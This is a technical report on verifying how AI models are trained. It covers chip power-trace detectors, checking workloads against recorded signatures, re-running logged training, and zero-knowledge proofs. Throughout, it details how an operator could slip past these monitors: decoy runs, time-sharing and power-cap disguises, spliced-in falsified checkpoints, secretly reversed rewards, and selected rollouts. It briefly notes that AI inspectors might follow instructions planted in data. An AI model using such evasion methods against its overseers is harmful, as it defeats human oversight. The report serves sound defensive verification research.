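- a decoy that runs the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update and then discards the result
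- a job that computes gradients but never updates the weights
- a program unrelated to AI that repeats a cycle like that of training
- a power controller that switches the load up and down every 2.5 seconds
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves, about nine every ten seconds

Each detector labelled at least 97 percent of the records from every load as training. One was a random forest based on the shape of the power signal, like the one that Rahman and Tajdari used, so the problem extends beyond simple tests for a rhythm.

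The simulation treats a run that discards its updates as ordinary training, so the decoy's result doesn't prove that a real decoy would leave an identical trace. For example, the chip might have to copy the old weights back to discard an update, and a fast sensor might detect the copying. In Kimpson's measurements on a real H200, the detector flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, just as it flagged real training. However, that detector flags any work that differs from the declared work, so it wasn't designed to tell the two apart. The recordings are public, and someone could use them to train one that can.

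Kimpson and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on their simulation. A detector's output depends only on the trace, so any detector, however sophisticated, must flag two loads equally often if their traces have the same statistical distribution. They add that a faster sensor would not expose the decoy, because the decoy actually performs the optimizer update that such sensors are meant to detect.

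The argument also applies to rewards. A verifier can distinguish two objectives only if the distributions of their traces differ. A run that discards its updates is an extreme case, because its objective has no effect on the model. If such a run is hard to distinguish from one that keeps its updates, two rewards should usually be even harder to distinguish, unless one of them changes the length or timing of the rollouts.

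### Power that depends on the data

The argument from identical schedules is incomplete, because a chip's power also depends on the numbers it processes. More transistors switch when more bits change from one value to the next. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied pairs of large matrices on an A100. When every entry in a matrix had the same value, the chip drew about 239 watts. With random entries it drew about 398 watts, or 67 percent more, for the same number of operations.

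Later tests found a smaller effect. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Gregersen and colleagues (2024) varied the distribution of the values, the similarity of their bits, their positions and the number of zeros. Power changed by up to almost 40 percent on an A100, and the researchers repeated some of the tests on other chips, including the H100. For a given number format, the running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Bhalachandra and colleagues, however, measured a slowdown of about 4 percent with random values, which brought the chip close to its power limit. Data can therefore change power draw considerably, but it has much less effect on timing, and the detectors described earlier rely heavily on timing.

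These experiments compared extremes that rarely occur in training. The weights and intermediate results of a language model vary from one entry to the next, so they are much closer to the random case than to the constant one. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that power rose quickly once more than about 6 percent of a matrix was random. Multiplying a matrix with half its entries set to zero drew as much power as multiplying a fully random one if the zeros were evenly spread. They also used 64-bit numbers, while training mostly uses 16-bit or smaller ones. Two training runs that differ only in their reward would probably differ in power by far less than 67 or 40 percent.

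Reversing a reward should be especially hard to detect in a hardware trace. Suppose two runs start from the same weights and the same rollouts, with opposite advantages and no penalty from a reference model. The forward passes are identical. In the backward pass, every error has the same size but the opposite sign. A floating-point number stores its sign in a separate bit, and if all the signs in a sequence flip, the number of bits that change from one value to the next stays the same. The circuits that add the products might respond slightly differently to negative numbers, but the two traces should be almost identical in the first step. After that the weights diverge slowly, because, as noted earlier, more than 95 percent of them may keep the same 16-bit value from one RL step to the next.

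Zero advantages are a more promising target. If all the answers to a prompt receive the same score, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the backward pass then multiplies long blocks of zeros. In the A100 experiments, zeros in large blocks lowered power more than evenly spread zeros did. A sensitive probe might reveal how often all the answers in a group succeed or fail together, which gives a rough idea of how difficult the tasks are for the model. The probe would not reveal what the tasks are, and the share of zeros would be the same if the reward were reversed. Some systems discard such groups before training, which removes this signal.

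Even if different rewards produced measurably different power draw, a verifier would need labelled recordings of the same model trained on the same data with each candidate reward to learn which difference corresponds to which reward. A verifier with enough access to make those recordings would probably have easier ways to find out what the operator was rewarding.

### What a more sensitive sensor would expose

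Attackers have extracted much more detailed information from hardware than whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the architectures and weights of neural networks from physical side channels, which are traces such as magnetic fields. If an observer can recover billions of secret weights, it may seem strange that they can't recover a reward.

A model's architecture is relatively easy to recover from hardware signals because the number and size of its layers determine the order and length of the matrix multiplications, which affect the signal's timing. The reward doesn't change the order or length of these multiplications, so the timing is little help in inferring it.

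Weights don't affect the schedule either, so an attacker has to use the small differences in power that depend on data. The attacker usually guesses the value of one weight, predicts how the signal should vary across many known inputs, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. A chip running at half its rated speed performs about 50 million operations between successive samples of a probe that takes 10 million samples a second, so any one multiplication contributes very little to the signal. The attacker has to average over many measurements to isolate its effect, and the weight has to stay fixed throughout.

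An advantage is a poor target for this method because it applies to one token in one step and then disappears. A reward program is also a poor target because it usually runs on the host computer's processor, which a probe on the AI chip's supply cable would not measure. A reward model is a better target because its weights stay fixed throughout the run. An attacker who knew the rollouts could in principle collect many measurements and recover the weights, which would give them a copy of the reward function. But a verifier who could do this could probably also steal the weights of any other model the operator runs.

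Recovering the text that the model writes may be a more practical way to infer the objective. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, chosen according to the token. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from these choices. An observer who could reconstruct rollouts this way might compare text from the beginning and end of a run and infer what the training had favoured. This comparison would have made the 2019 model's turn to negative writing obvious. Nobody appears to have tried this on an RL run, and the observer would need far more detail than a building's power meter provides.

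The same ability would expose customers' conversations on any chip that served customers. An operator would have good reason to refuse a sensor that could read those conversations or copy a model worth billions of dollars, and a government would worry about a rival state's inspectors installing one. Operators are therefore least likely to accept the sensors with the best chance of revealing something about content.

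A verifier could reduce the risk by using a slower sensor. A rate of about 39,000 samples a second was nearly enough for full accuracy in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At that rate, each sample covers about 13 billion operations instead of 50 million, which should make weights much harder to recover. The slower sensor may not protect the architecture, because the current in the earlier example rises and falls with the model's layers only about 250 times a second.

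Another option is to process the signal inside a sealed device. Kimpson's detector reduces each five-second window, which contains about a million samples, to 25 numbers that do not depend on the size of the current. A device that released only those numbers, or only an alarm, would reveal much less than the raw recording. The operator would need to check that the device kept no other data, and the verifier would need to check that the operator had not altered the device.

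## Checking a declared workload against its recorded signature

A detector that infers a chip's workload usually needs examples of forbidden work, and an operator can look for disguises the examples don't cover. To avoid this problem, Scher and Thiergart proposed having the operator declare what its chips will run. The verifier then records what that work looks like on the operator's own hardware, and any later reading that doesn't match the recordings raises an alarm. In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of this signature check with a sensor outside the chip. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including disguised ones, but the test used only one chip and one very small model.

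### How the check would work

An inspector first gets temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its usual permitted jobs, such as inference on its most popular models, while the inspector confirms that the chips are running that code and takes readings. The inspector then builds a detector from the readings. After that, the inspector needs to see the code again only if new readings stop matching the earlier ones or the operator introduces a new kind of work.

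Scher and Thiergart give two reasons to expect this check to be harder to cheat than an ordinary classifier. The recordings come from the same chips and software as the later readings, so the detector doesn't have to work across different set-ups. The operator also has to match something much more specific, because the training would have to reproduce the pattern of a particular permitted job. A simple utilization test would be easier to pass. In their example, training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent, so an operator could pass by training at half speed, and a state might accept the delay.

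They also expect the readings to depend little on the data. A model should produce much the same readings whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore record signatures using harmless prompts and never see the sensitive ones.

Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on its own secured chips. The operator then can't interfere with the recording, but the signature has to carry over to different chips. If the verifier's chips come from a manufacturer that sides with the operator, a hidden backdoor could also alter the signature.

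In this variant, the verifier adds up the chip-hours that match a declared signature and estimates how much work the rest could have done. Suppose 98 percent of the chip-hours match on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The other 2 percent come to 480 chip-hours a day. At half the chips' rated speed, those would add up to 10^22 operations in about 12 days, the threshold at which the draft treaty discussed earlier requires approval. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the saved time for something else.

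### The November 2026 study

Kimpson put a current probe on the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 62 runs, or 23.4 hours in all. Every AI job used a language model with 168 million weights, about 190 times smaller than the larger Olmo model. The permitted work was prefill, decode and leaving the chip idle. The forbidden work was full fine-tuning and LoRA, some of it undisguised and some hidden in one of five ways:

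- time-sharing, which alternates between training and inference
- co-location, which runs training and inference as two programs on the chip at once
- jitter, which varies the timing of the training steps
- padding, which also changes their timing
- a power cap, which lowers the chip's power limit

The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easily a window can be separated from the recorded ones. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of the recorded windows, picks one of 25 features at random, and splits the sample at a random value. It then splits each part again, and so on. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate, while an unusual one takes few. The score is:

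score = 2^(−d/c)

Here d is the average number of splits needed to separate the window, and c is the typical number for the sample size used to build each tree. With the software's default of 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2. A window that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs five scores 0.71.

Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of permitted work and set the threshold with 340 more from a different day, half of them decode and half idle. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 5 percent of those windows exceeded. The detector flagged every window of co-location and at least 99.9 percent of the windows for each of the other disguises, although it was built without any examples of training workloads.

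Continuous monitoring used the three-of-five alarm rule described earlier. The test day included 188 complete episodes of time-shared training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of decoding, though the test was too short to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. The test day included no permitted prefill. The decode recordings offer some further reassurance, because across five runs on four different days the detector flagged only the first window of each run, and a single flagged window doesn't trigger an alarm.

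Even one alarm in 8.8 hours would be a high rate for a large site. If every chip had the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would produce about 110 alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or much lower.

The disguises were also easier to detect than a determined operator's might be, because Kimpson did not adjust them to get past this detector. The recordings don't include LoRA diluted with inference, which was the hardest disguise for the earlier classifiers to detect.

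### How to record a reference

The recordings of permitted work are called the reference. They have two parts, one for building the detector and one for setting its threshold. Kimpson's experiments with faulty references suggest a procedure of five steps:

1. Witness the recording. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to accept training. In the tests, it took well under a tenth of the reference to hide some later training completely.
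2. Cover every declared workload. When the reference left out prefill, the detector flagged 100 percent of prefill windows. When it included prefill, the detector flagged one of 170, although it had learned from those same windows.
3. Record over several days. A reference taken from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29 percent of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent of the windows from the rest of its own run. Part of the problem was that the reference was so short. The full one, which spanned several days, flagged 0.6 percent.
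4. Set the threshold with separate recordings of work that the detector has already learned. In one test, the detector had learned only decode, but the recordings for the threshold also included an idle chip. The idle windows looked so unfamiliar that they pushed the threshold up to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.
5. Test the monitor with known training. The working monitor flagged 100 percent of undisguised training, and the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 percent. The tests should include training hidden alongside inference, because some faulty monitors still flag undisguised training while missing the hidden kind.

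Some faults are easy to notice. When both parts of the reference left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. But a contaminated reference can go unnoticed, because the monitor raises no alarm during either permitted work or hidden training. A long period without alarms is therefore not evidence that the monitor works, so a verifier should repeat the fifth step regularly.

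The measuring equipment can also affect the reference. The detector flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on one day and 9 percent the next. Kimpson's equipment had no filter to remove variations too fast for it to follow, so these appeared in the recordings as signals at false frequencies. On an idle chip, where the current is small, the false signals could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. The idle recordings largely determined the threshold, so different equipment might have produced a different threshold.

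A commercial operator would also have far more workloads to declare. If it served 20 models and the verifier recorded prefill and decode for each at three levels of traffic, there would be 120 workloads. Recording each on three different days for 14 minutes, about the length of one of the study's decode runs, would take 84 hours of chip time. That would be manageable, but inspectors would need to see the code again whenever a software update changed the signatures. A longer list of permitted patterns would probably also make it easier to find one that hidden training could imitate. Kimpson did not test how performance changes as the list grows.

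### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that the chip did something unlike its declared work. That could be training, but the monitor was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the detector flagged runs that discarded all their updates. A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, because hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The scores are probably this close because the detector uses an isolation forest. Once a window lies outside the range of the recorded ones, moving it further away barely changes the number of splits needed to separate it.

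If an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, the verifier doesn't need to know at first what the undeclared work was, because the operator has to explain it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration or a necessary change to the software.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes visits to resolve an inconsistency in a state's declaration. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, and the state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets. A day's notice would be too long for a data centre, where an operator could delete a program in seconds. The inspectors would need to be on site already, or the operator would have to keep records that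 it couldn't alter. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often they could investigate.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter can't confirm by itself that the declared computation ran, even when the reading matches the reference. Confirming that takes a separate check, such as rerunning part of the computation.

### The comparison with warhead templates

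Inspectors who verify nuclear disarmament face a similar problem, because states won't let them look inside warheads. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe two ways to check that a sealed object is what its owner declares. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as containing more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine. Classifiers that detect general signs of training are like attribute tests, and the signature check is like a template test. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat.

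Template tests can work with very little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that compares only 16 numbers. Its predecessor has confirmed the identities of plutonium cores in sealed containers at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, since 1994. The 25 numbers in Kimpson's detector could therefore plausibly be enough to recognize a workload.

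Recognizing a genuine warhead or workload is easier than ruling out every fake, though. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, simulated several kinds of fake warhead and found that many radiation signatures are not unique, so a fake might pass. Systems that compared only a few numbers also had trouble recognizing genuine warheads of different ages, much as it was hard to match decode from other days to a reference recorded on a single day.

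The most basic difficulty with templates is proving that the first warhead is genuine. Yan and Glaser describe one solution, which is to choose it at random from the weapons deployed on missiles, where a state is unlikely to rely on fakes. A verifier could similarly record randomly chosen chips while they serve real customers. This would be weaker evidence, because a chip can serve customers and train a model at the same time, so the verifier would still have to check the code. A company may also update its inference software every few weeks, much more often than warheads change.

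### Could a declaration name a training method?

The declared work in the study was all inference or idle time. An operator could also declare a kind of training, such as supervised fine-tuning only, and the verifier could treat any other kind as undeclared. Scher and Thiergart give training GPT-2 on different kinds of data as one example of a workload that might have a signature. Nobody appears to have tested whether a signature check can enforce a declaration about training method.

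In Kimpson's experiments with contaminated references, a detector whose reference contained a small amount of training flagged none of the windows from a new full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window from a LoRA run. This suggests that a detector that has learned to accept one kind of training doesn't necessarily accept another. The evidence is weak, because Kimpson was studying contamination and drew the added windows at random from a group of runs that included both methods. LoRA is also one of the easier kinds of training to tell apart from full fine-tuning.

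The scores suggest that finer distinctions would be difficult. The disguise closest to permitted work was a co-location run in which neither program paused for the other. Its lowest window score was 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629. But the threshold depends on which recordings set it and could plausibly have been as high as 0.641. The margin would then have been 0.017, which by the formula above is about 0.4 of a split out of roughly six. A few ordinary decode windows scored higher than that window of hidden training.

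That thin margin separates training from inference. Full fine-tuning and continued pretraining can involve the same computation, so the margin between them could be zero. Kimpson adapted the current features from a set meant to separate training from inference, so different features might help with LoRA or reinforcement learning (RL).

A synchronous RL run could go undetected if the operator declares both inference and supervised fine-tuning on the same chips. The detector scores each five-second window separately, so it could match the run's generation phases to declared inference and its training phases to declared fine-tuning. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare the order of the windows with a declared schedule. Allowing only fine-tuning on those chips would help, unless the operator moved generation to chips declared for inference.

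Another obstacle is that the signature of a fine-tuning run may change with the model, batch size, example length and number of chips, all of which developers adjust often. A narrow reference signature would raise false alarms whenever they did, but broadening it might let other kinds of training pass. The check seems better suited to large inference services, where Scher and Thiergart expect a few kinds of workload to account for much of the computing.

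Researchers could run a first test on Kimpson's public recordings, which include full fine-tuning and LoRA. They would add full fine-tuning to the reference, set the threshold with runs from another day, and measure how often the detector flagged LoRA runs and how often it wrongly flagged new full fine-tuning runs. Testing other kinds of training would require new recordings, such as those from the larger experiment proposed earlier.

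## Training records and re-computation as evidence of method and objective

The best evidence of a run's method and objective is a training record that the operator keeps and the verifier checks by re-running parts of the training. The record contains the code, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints of the weights saved throughout the run. The verifier picks stretches of the run at random, repeats each one from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The designs for doing this with a frontier model have not yet been implemented, and the verifier can't find work that the operator left out of the record by checking the record alone. Power meters and other sensors are most useful for finding that missing work.

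### Why a re-run exposes the objective

In reinforcement learning (RL), a power trace doesn't reveal the advantage computed for each token from the reward, but that advantage determines which way the weights move. Suppose an operator rewarded flattery but declared that it rewarded accuracy. The verifier starts from the same checkpoint and rollouts, scores the rollouts with the declared reward code, and recomputes the update. The weights then move in a different direction and don't match the operator's next checkpoint.

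The mismatch can be large. If the operator had secretly reversed the reward, plain gradient descent would produce two updates of the same size in opposite directions, so after one step the two sets of weights would be twice as far from each other as from the starting weights. With Adam, the gap would be smaller at first because its running averages carry over from earlier steps. The verifier should compare the more precise 32-bit copies of the weights, since most of the 16-bit values may not change in a single RL step.

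To pass the check, the operator has to hand over the reward code it used, or other code that gives the same numbers. Inspectors who can read that code can learn things that sensor data doesn't show, such as the discount factor, which is a setting in the code. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning would probably have been visible too, because the scoring program received the reasoning as input.

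### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that later designs build on. It has three parts:

1. At random times, each chip's built-in software copies the model weights in its memory. It stores a hash of them where the operator can't change it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
2. The operator keeps a "training transcript" for every run, with the settings, random seed, loss function, data and checkpoints. The transcript has to explain the weights that the chips recorded.
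3. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so the verifier knows which chips exist and can inspect a random sample.

Among the things a verifier could learn from a transcript, Shavit lists the share of steps that used RL.

Smaller training runs require more inspections to catch. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s, each of which records its weights about once every ten days. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations within 30 days, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips a year. For a run of 3 × 10^23 operations, about the size of GPT-3, they would have to check about 24,000. Shavit also estimates that about 230 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

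The scheme's main weakness is that an operator might invent a transcript, for example by claiming that the recorded weights were just a run's random starting weights. Shavit would therefore require operators to generate each run's starting weights from a known formula and a short seed, which the verifier can check. This would also stop an operator from presenting one long run as several short ones. The operator could also publish a hash of its settings and data before training, when it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record. Shavit built on an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method. He left a secure version as an open problem.

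He also left open how to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something else, such as modelling the climate. Without a way to tell, some chips would have to be exempt from recording. A verifier could use the single-chip detectors described earlier to watch the exempt chips for signs of training.

### How many segments to check

A verifier can't repeat a whole frontier run, but a few hundred random checks can rule out widespread falsification. If a fraction p of the record's segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

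P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 checks miss them all is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks barely depends on the length of the run, so the verifier needs to check a smaller share of the segments in a longer run.

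The larger Olmo model took 1.5 million pretraining steps. If the verifier divided them into 15,000 segments of 100 steps, checking 300 of them would repeat 2 percent of the run. This would take 21,000 chip-hours, or about two weeks on 64 chips. Storage is a bigger problem, because 15,000 checkpoints of 384 gigabytes would take up 5.8 petabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientific training runs, reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes one hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the developer deletes the rest. The random numbers must not exist until after the hash is public, or the developer could falsify only the segments that nobody will check. Pretraining often makes only about one pass through its data, so verifying it this way would require shorter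 periods, such as a day.

The 95 percent figure assumes that the operator falsified 150 of the 15,000 segments, but a careful operator might need to falsify only one. It could secretly train the model on other chips with a forbidden reward, then insert the new weights between two genuine checkpoints. The 300 random checks would include that segment only 2 percent of the time. A long secret run would probably cause an unusually large jump in the weights, though a short one might not. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints takes far less compute than re-running the training, so the verifier could measure every distance before the operator deletes anything and always re-run the segments with the largest jumps.

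### When an honest re-run doesn't match

Two runs of the same training code can end with slightly different weights even when no one has cheated, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips add up many numbers at once, in an order that can vary with timing, and the small differences grow as training continues.

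One solution is to allow for some difference between the re-run and the original. Shavit's test accepts a re-run if its weights are close enough to the operator's. *SciCheck* compares the gap between the two sets of weights with how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients at the operator's checkpoint with those at the end of the re-run. All these tests leave room for small deliberate changes, such as making one part of a reward count slightly more, and an operator could make the same small change in every segment.

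The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order, so that a re-run matches exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, using a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. Training took 1.6 percent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent longer with texts of 8,192. Fixing the order is harder for very large models, because developers also split each layer across the chips in a server. For large exchanges between those chips, the existing settings that guarantee a fixed order reduce bandwidth by 64 or 89 percent. The researchers propose writing a new program for this exchange.

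Even a perfectly repeatable run can fail a check because chips sometimes make undetected errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which implies 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. An operator could therefore blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing deliberate changes from chip errors as an unsolved problem.

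### Re-running without giving away secrets

Operators won't hand rivals their training code, data and weights. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the full transcript there, and the verifier learns only whether the hashes matched and the run followed the rules.

Building chips that rival states both trust may be unrealistic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to do without them:

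1. Taps on every network link into and out of a group of chips compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives a copy of what the taps send, so it can confirm that they reveal nothing else.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself and lists what each part of it was.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator must load the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, and it fails the check if the data are missing or don't match.
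4. At least three separate systems repeat the work. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. If the systems agree, they release a short verdict, which both sides can read.

The design works with existing chips and can mostly use ordinary network equipment. Cankaya thinks it should cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent. But nobody has built the whole system yet, and it suits inference better than training. An inference service can run on groups of a few hundred chips, and the taps mostly need to capture text. Training may need a boundary around the entire cluster or taps on its internal links, which in the Olmo example carry 16 terabytes of gradients every two seconds. Cankaya suggests sampling the internal traffic at random.

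*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its proprietary model. During training, the company sends the customer hashes of the values that pass between blocks of layers. The customer can later choose a block and a range of steps, and a protected area of a processor repeats only that part of the training. This keeps the model secret, but everyone has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Companies may accept that, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would.

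Secrecy also makes the objective harder to judge, because human inspectors can't read the reward code when it stays inside the sealed computers. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors could examine the evidence there and report only a verdict. But they might raise false alarms or follow instructions the operator planted in the data. For a rule about objectives, it might be simpler for the operator to disclose the reward code and keep the weights and data sealed.

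### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed computers. They are a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya has since called a version of his design outdated, partly because he had underestimated how soon such proofs might become practical.

Proving every operation in a frontier run would be hopelessly slow. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead let the chips train normally and prove only random samples of their work:

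1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers a private description of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data. The operator trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers.
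4. The auditor picks a step and some of its values. The operator repeats the calculation and proves that the values follow from the description and match the hashes.

For each set of values, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20.

For a model with 405 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers estimate that these measures would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly because numbers must be added in a fixed order. Proving one complete training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, but proving a single matrix multiplication would take 20 seconds and cost $12. A mix of about 10,600 proofs, most of them small, would cost $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million run.

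These figures are calculations for a system that doesn't exist. The researchers think a working prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The design also covers only pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token, and doesn't yet cover RL, where a verifier has the most reason to ask about the objective.

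If someone extended it to RL, it could enforce some rules on method without revealing anything else. The operator could commit in advance to claims such as a maximum number of operations or no RL phase, and every later proof would include a check that they hold. Each claim has to be precise enough for a program to test. Given an agreed definition of RL, a program could test whether the run included any, but it could not test whether the reward encourages deception.

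### Work left out of the record

An operator could keep a perfect record of a permitted run and train something else on the same chips. A verifier who re-ran the recorded training would find nothing wrong. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of how much computation the chips did.

Some of these comparisons are simple. The record gives the number of training steps, and a network tap can count the gradient exchanges. If the tap counts 1.6 million exchanges and the record contains 1.5 million steps, the operator would need to explain the difference. The record also gives the time of every step, so a verifier could look for a second repeating pattern in the building's power use. Kimpson's check against recorded signatures could flag undeclared work on a single chip.

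Total energy is a much weaker check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could fit within a power reading that the declared work might explain. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A verifier who doesn't know those numbers has to accept the highest figure. The operator can run the declared work on numbers that use little energy and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The resulting limit is:

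hidden work = the smaller of (2.14h + 0.26) and 2(1 − h)

h is the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses, and the result is in units of that capacity. The first expression is the hidden work that the spare energy allows. The 2.14 is (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The second is the hidden work that fits in the remaining time, given that the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two are equal at h = 0.42, where the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

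Ordinary training can be close to this worst case. Olmo's pretraining used about 41 percent of the chips' rated speed, although much of the rest may not be usable in practice. The limit also assumes the operator can make every choice in its own favour at once. When Kimpson and colleagues built cheating schedules, they hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum is between 0.41 and 1.16.

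Re-running the declared work narrows the range, because the verifier can measure how much energy that work uses with its real numbers:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also re-runs the declared work, but can't observe the chip's clock speed | About 1 |
| Re-runs the work and can observe the clock speed and where the data sit in memory | 0.34 |
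| The same, and hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.23 |
| Instead, hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model layers measured in 8-bit | 0.071 |
| The same, and the chip never goes fully idle | 0.059 |

The clock speed matters because a slower clock allows a lower voltage. No verifier can reliably observe the clock speed today, so re-running adds little to the power check. The 0.34 figure also assumes that energy measurements on the verifier's chips carry over almost exactly to the operator's. For hidden training of a frontier model, 0.23 may be more relevant, because Kimpson and colleagues expect such training to use 16-bit numbers.

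Even the tightest limits would allow a lot of hidden computation. If the limits applied to each of 1,000 A100s, the 0.34 limit would allow 10^22 hidden operations, the draft treaty's approval threshold, in about a day, and the 0.059 limit would allow them in about six days. These figures are rough because Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the calculation to a whole data centre.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes network taps at the data centre's outer boundary. These make it hard to get weights out unnoticed, which could make undeclared training less useful even though the taps neither measure nor prevent it. A tap or meter at a declared site can't detect chips the verifier doesn't know about, so every scheme here also depends on tracking chips from the factory or finding hidden data centres in other ways.

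### Rewards that depend on people, tools or other models

RL runs are easiest to check when a program scores the answers, for example by testing whether code works. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with these runs because the same answer always gets the same score and the scoring rule is in the program itself.

The verifier also has to check where the answers came from. Shavit's idea of committing to the data in advance doesn't work here, because the model writes the data during the run. The verifier could feed the stored answers back through the model and check that it would plausibly have written them. In the earlier example of an RL step with 17 million tokens, this would take about 45 seconds, compared with 207 seconds to generate the answers again. But an operator could generate ten answers, keep its favorite, and record only that one. That selection would be a second,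 hidden objective, and the stored answer would still look plausible. Committing to the random seeds in advance, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, would prevent this, because each seed gives only one answer. The verifier would then have to generate some of the answers again, using exactly the same arithmetic.

If a model uses outside tools during a rollout, re-running the step may not reproduce it. The same web search, for example, may give different results a month later. The operator would have to save every response, and a tap could hash the responses as they arrived so that nobody could invent them afterwards. Re-running the step with the saved responses would then confirm how the model used them, but not whether the websites that sent them were independent of the operator.

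A re-run can confirm that training used the stored human ratings, but it can't show why people gave them. An operator might have told its raters to prefer answers that favour a government, and those instructions may never have been on an AI chip. Inspectors could ask to see the instructions, or have other people rate a sample of the answers and compare the two sets of ratings.

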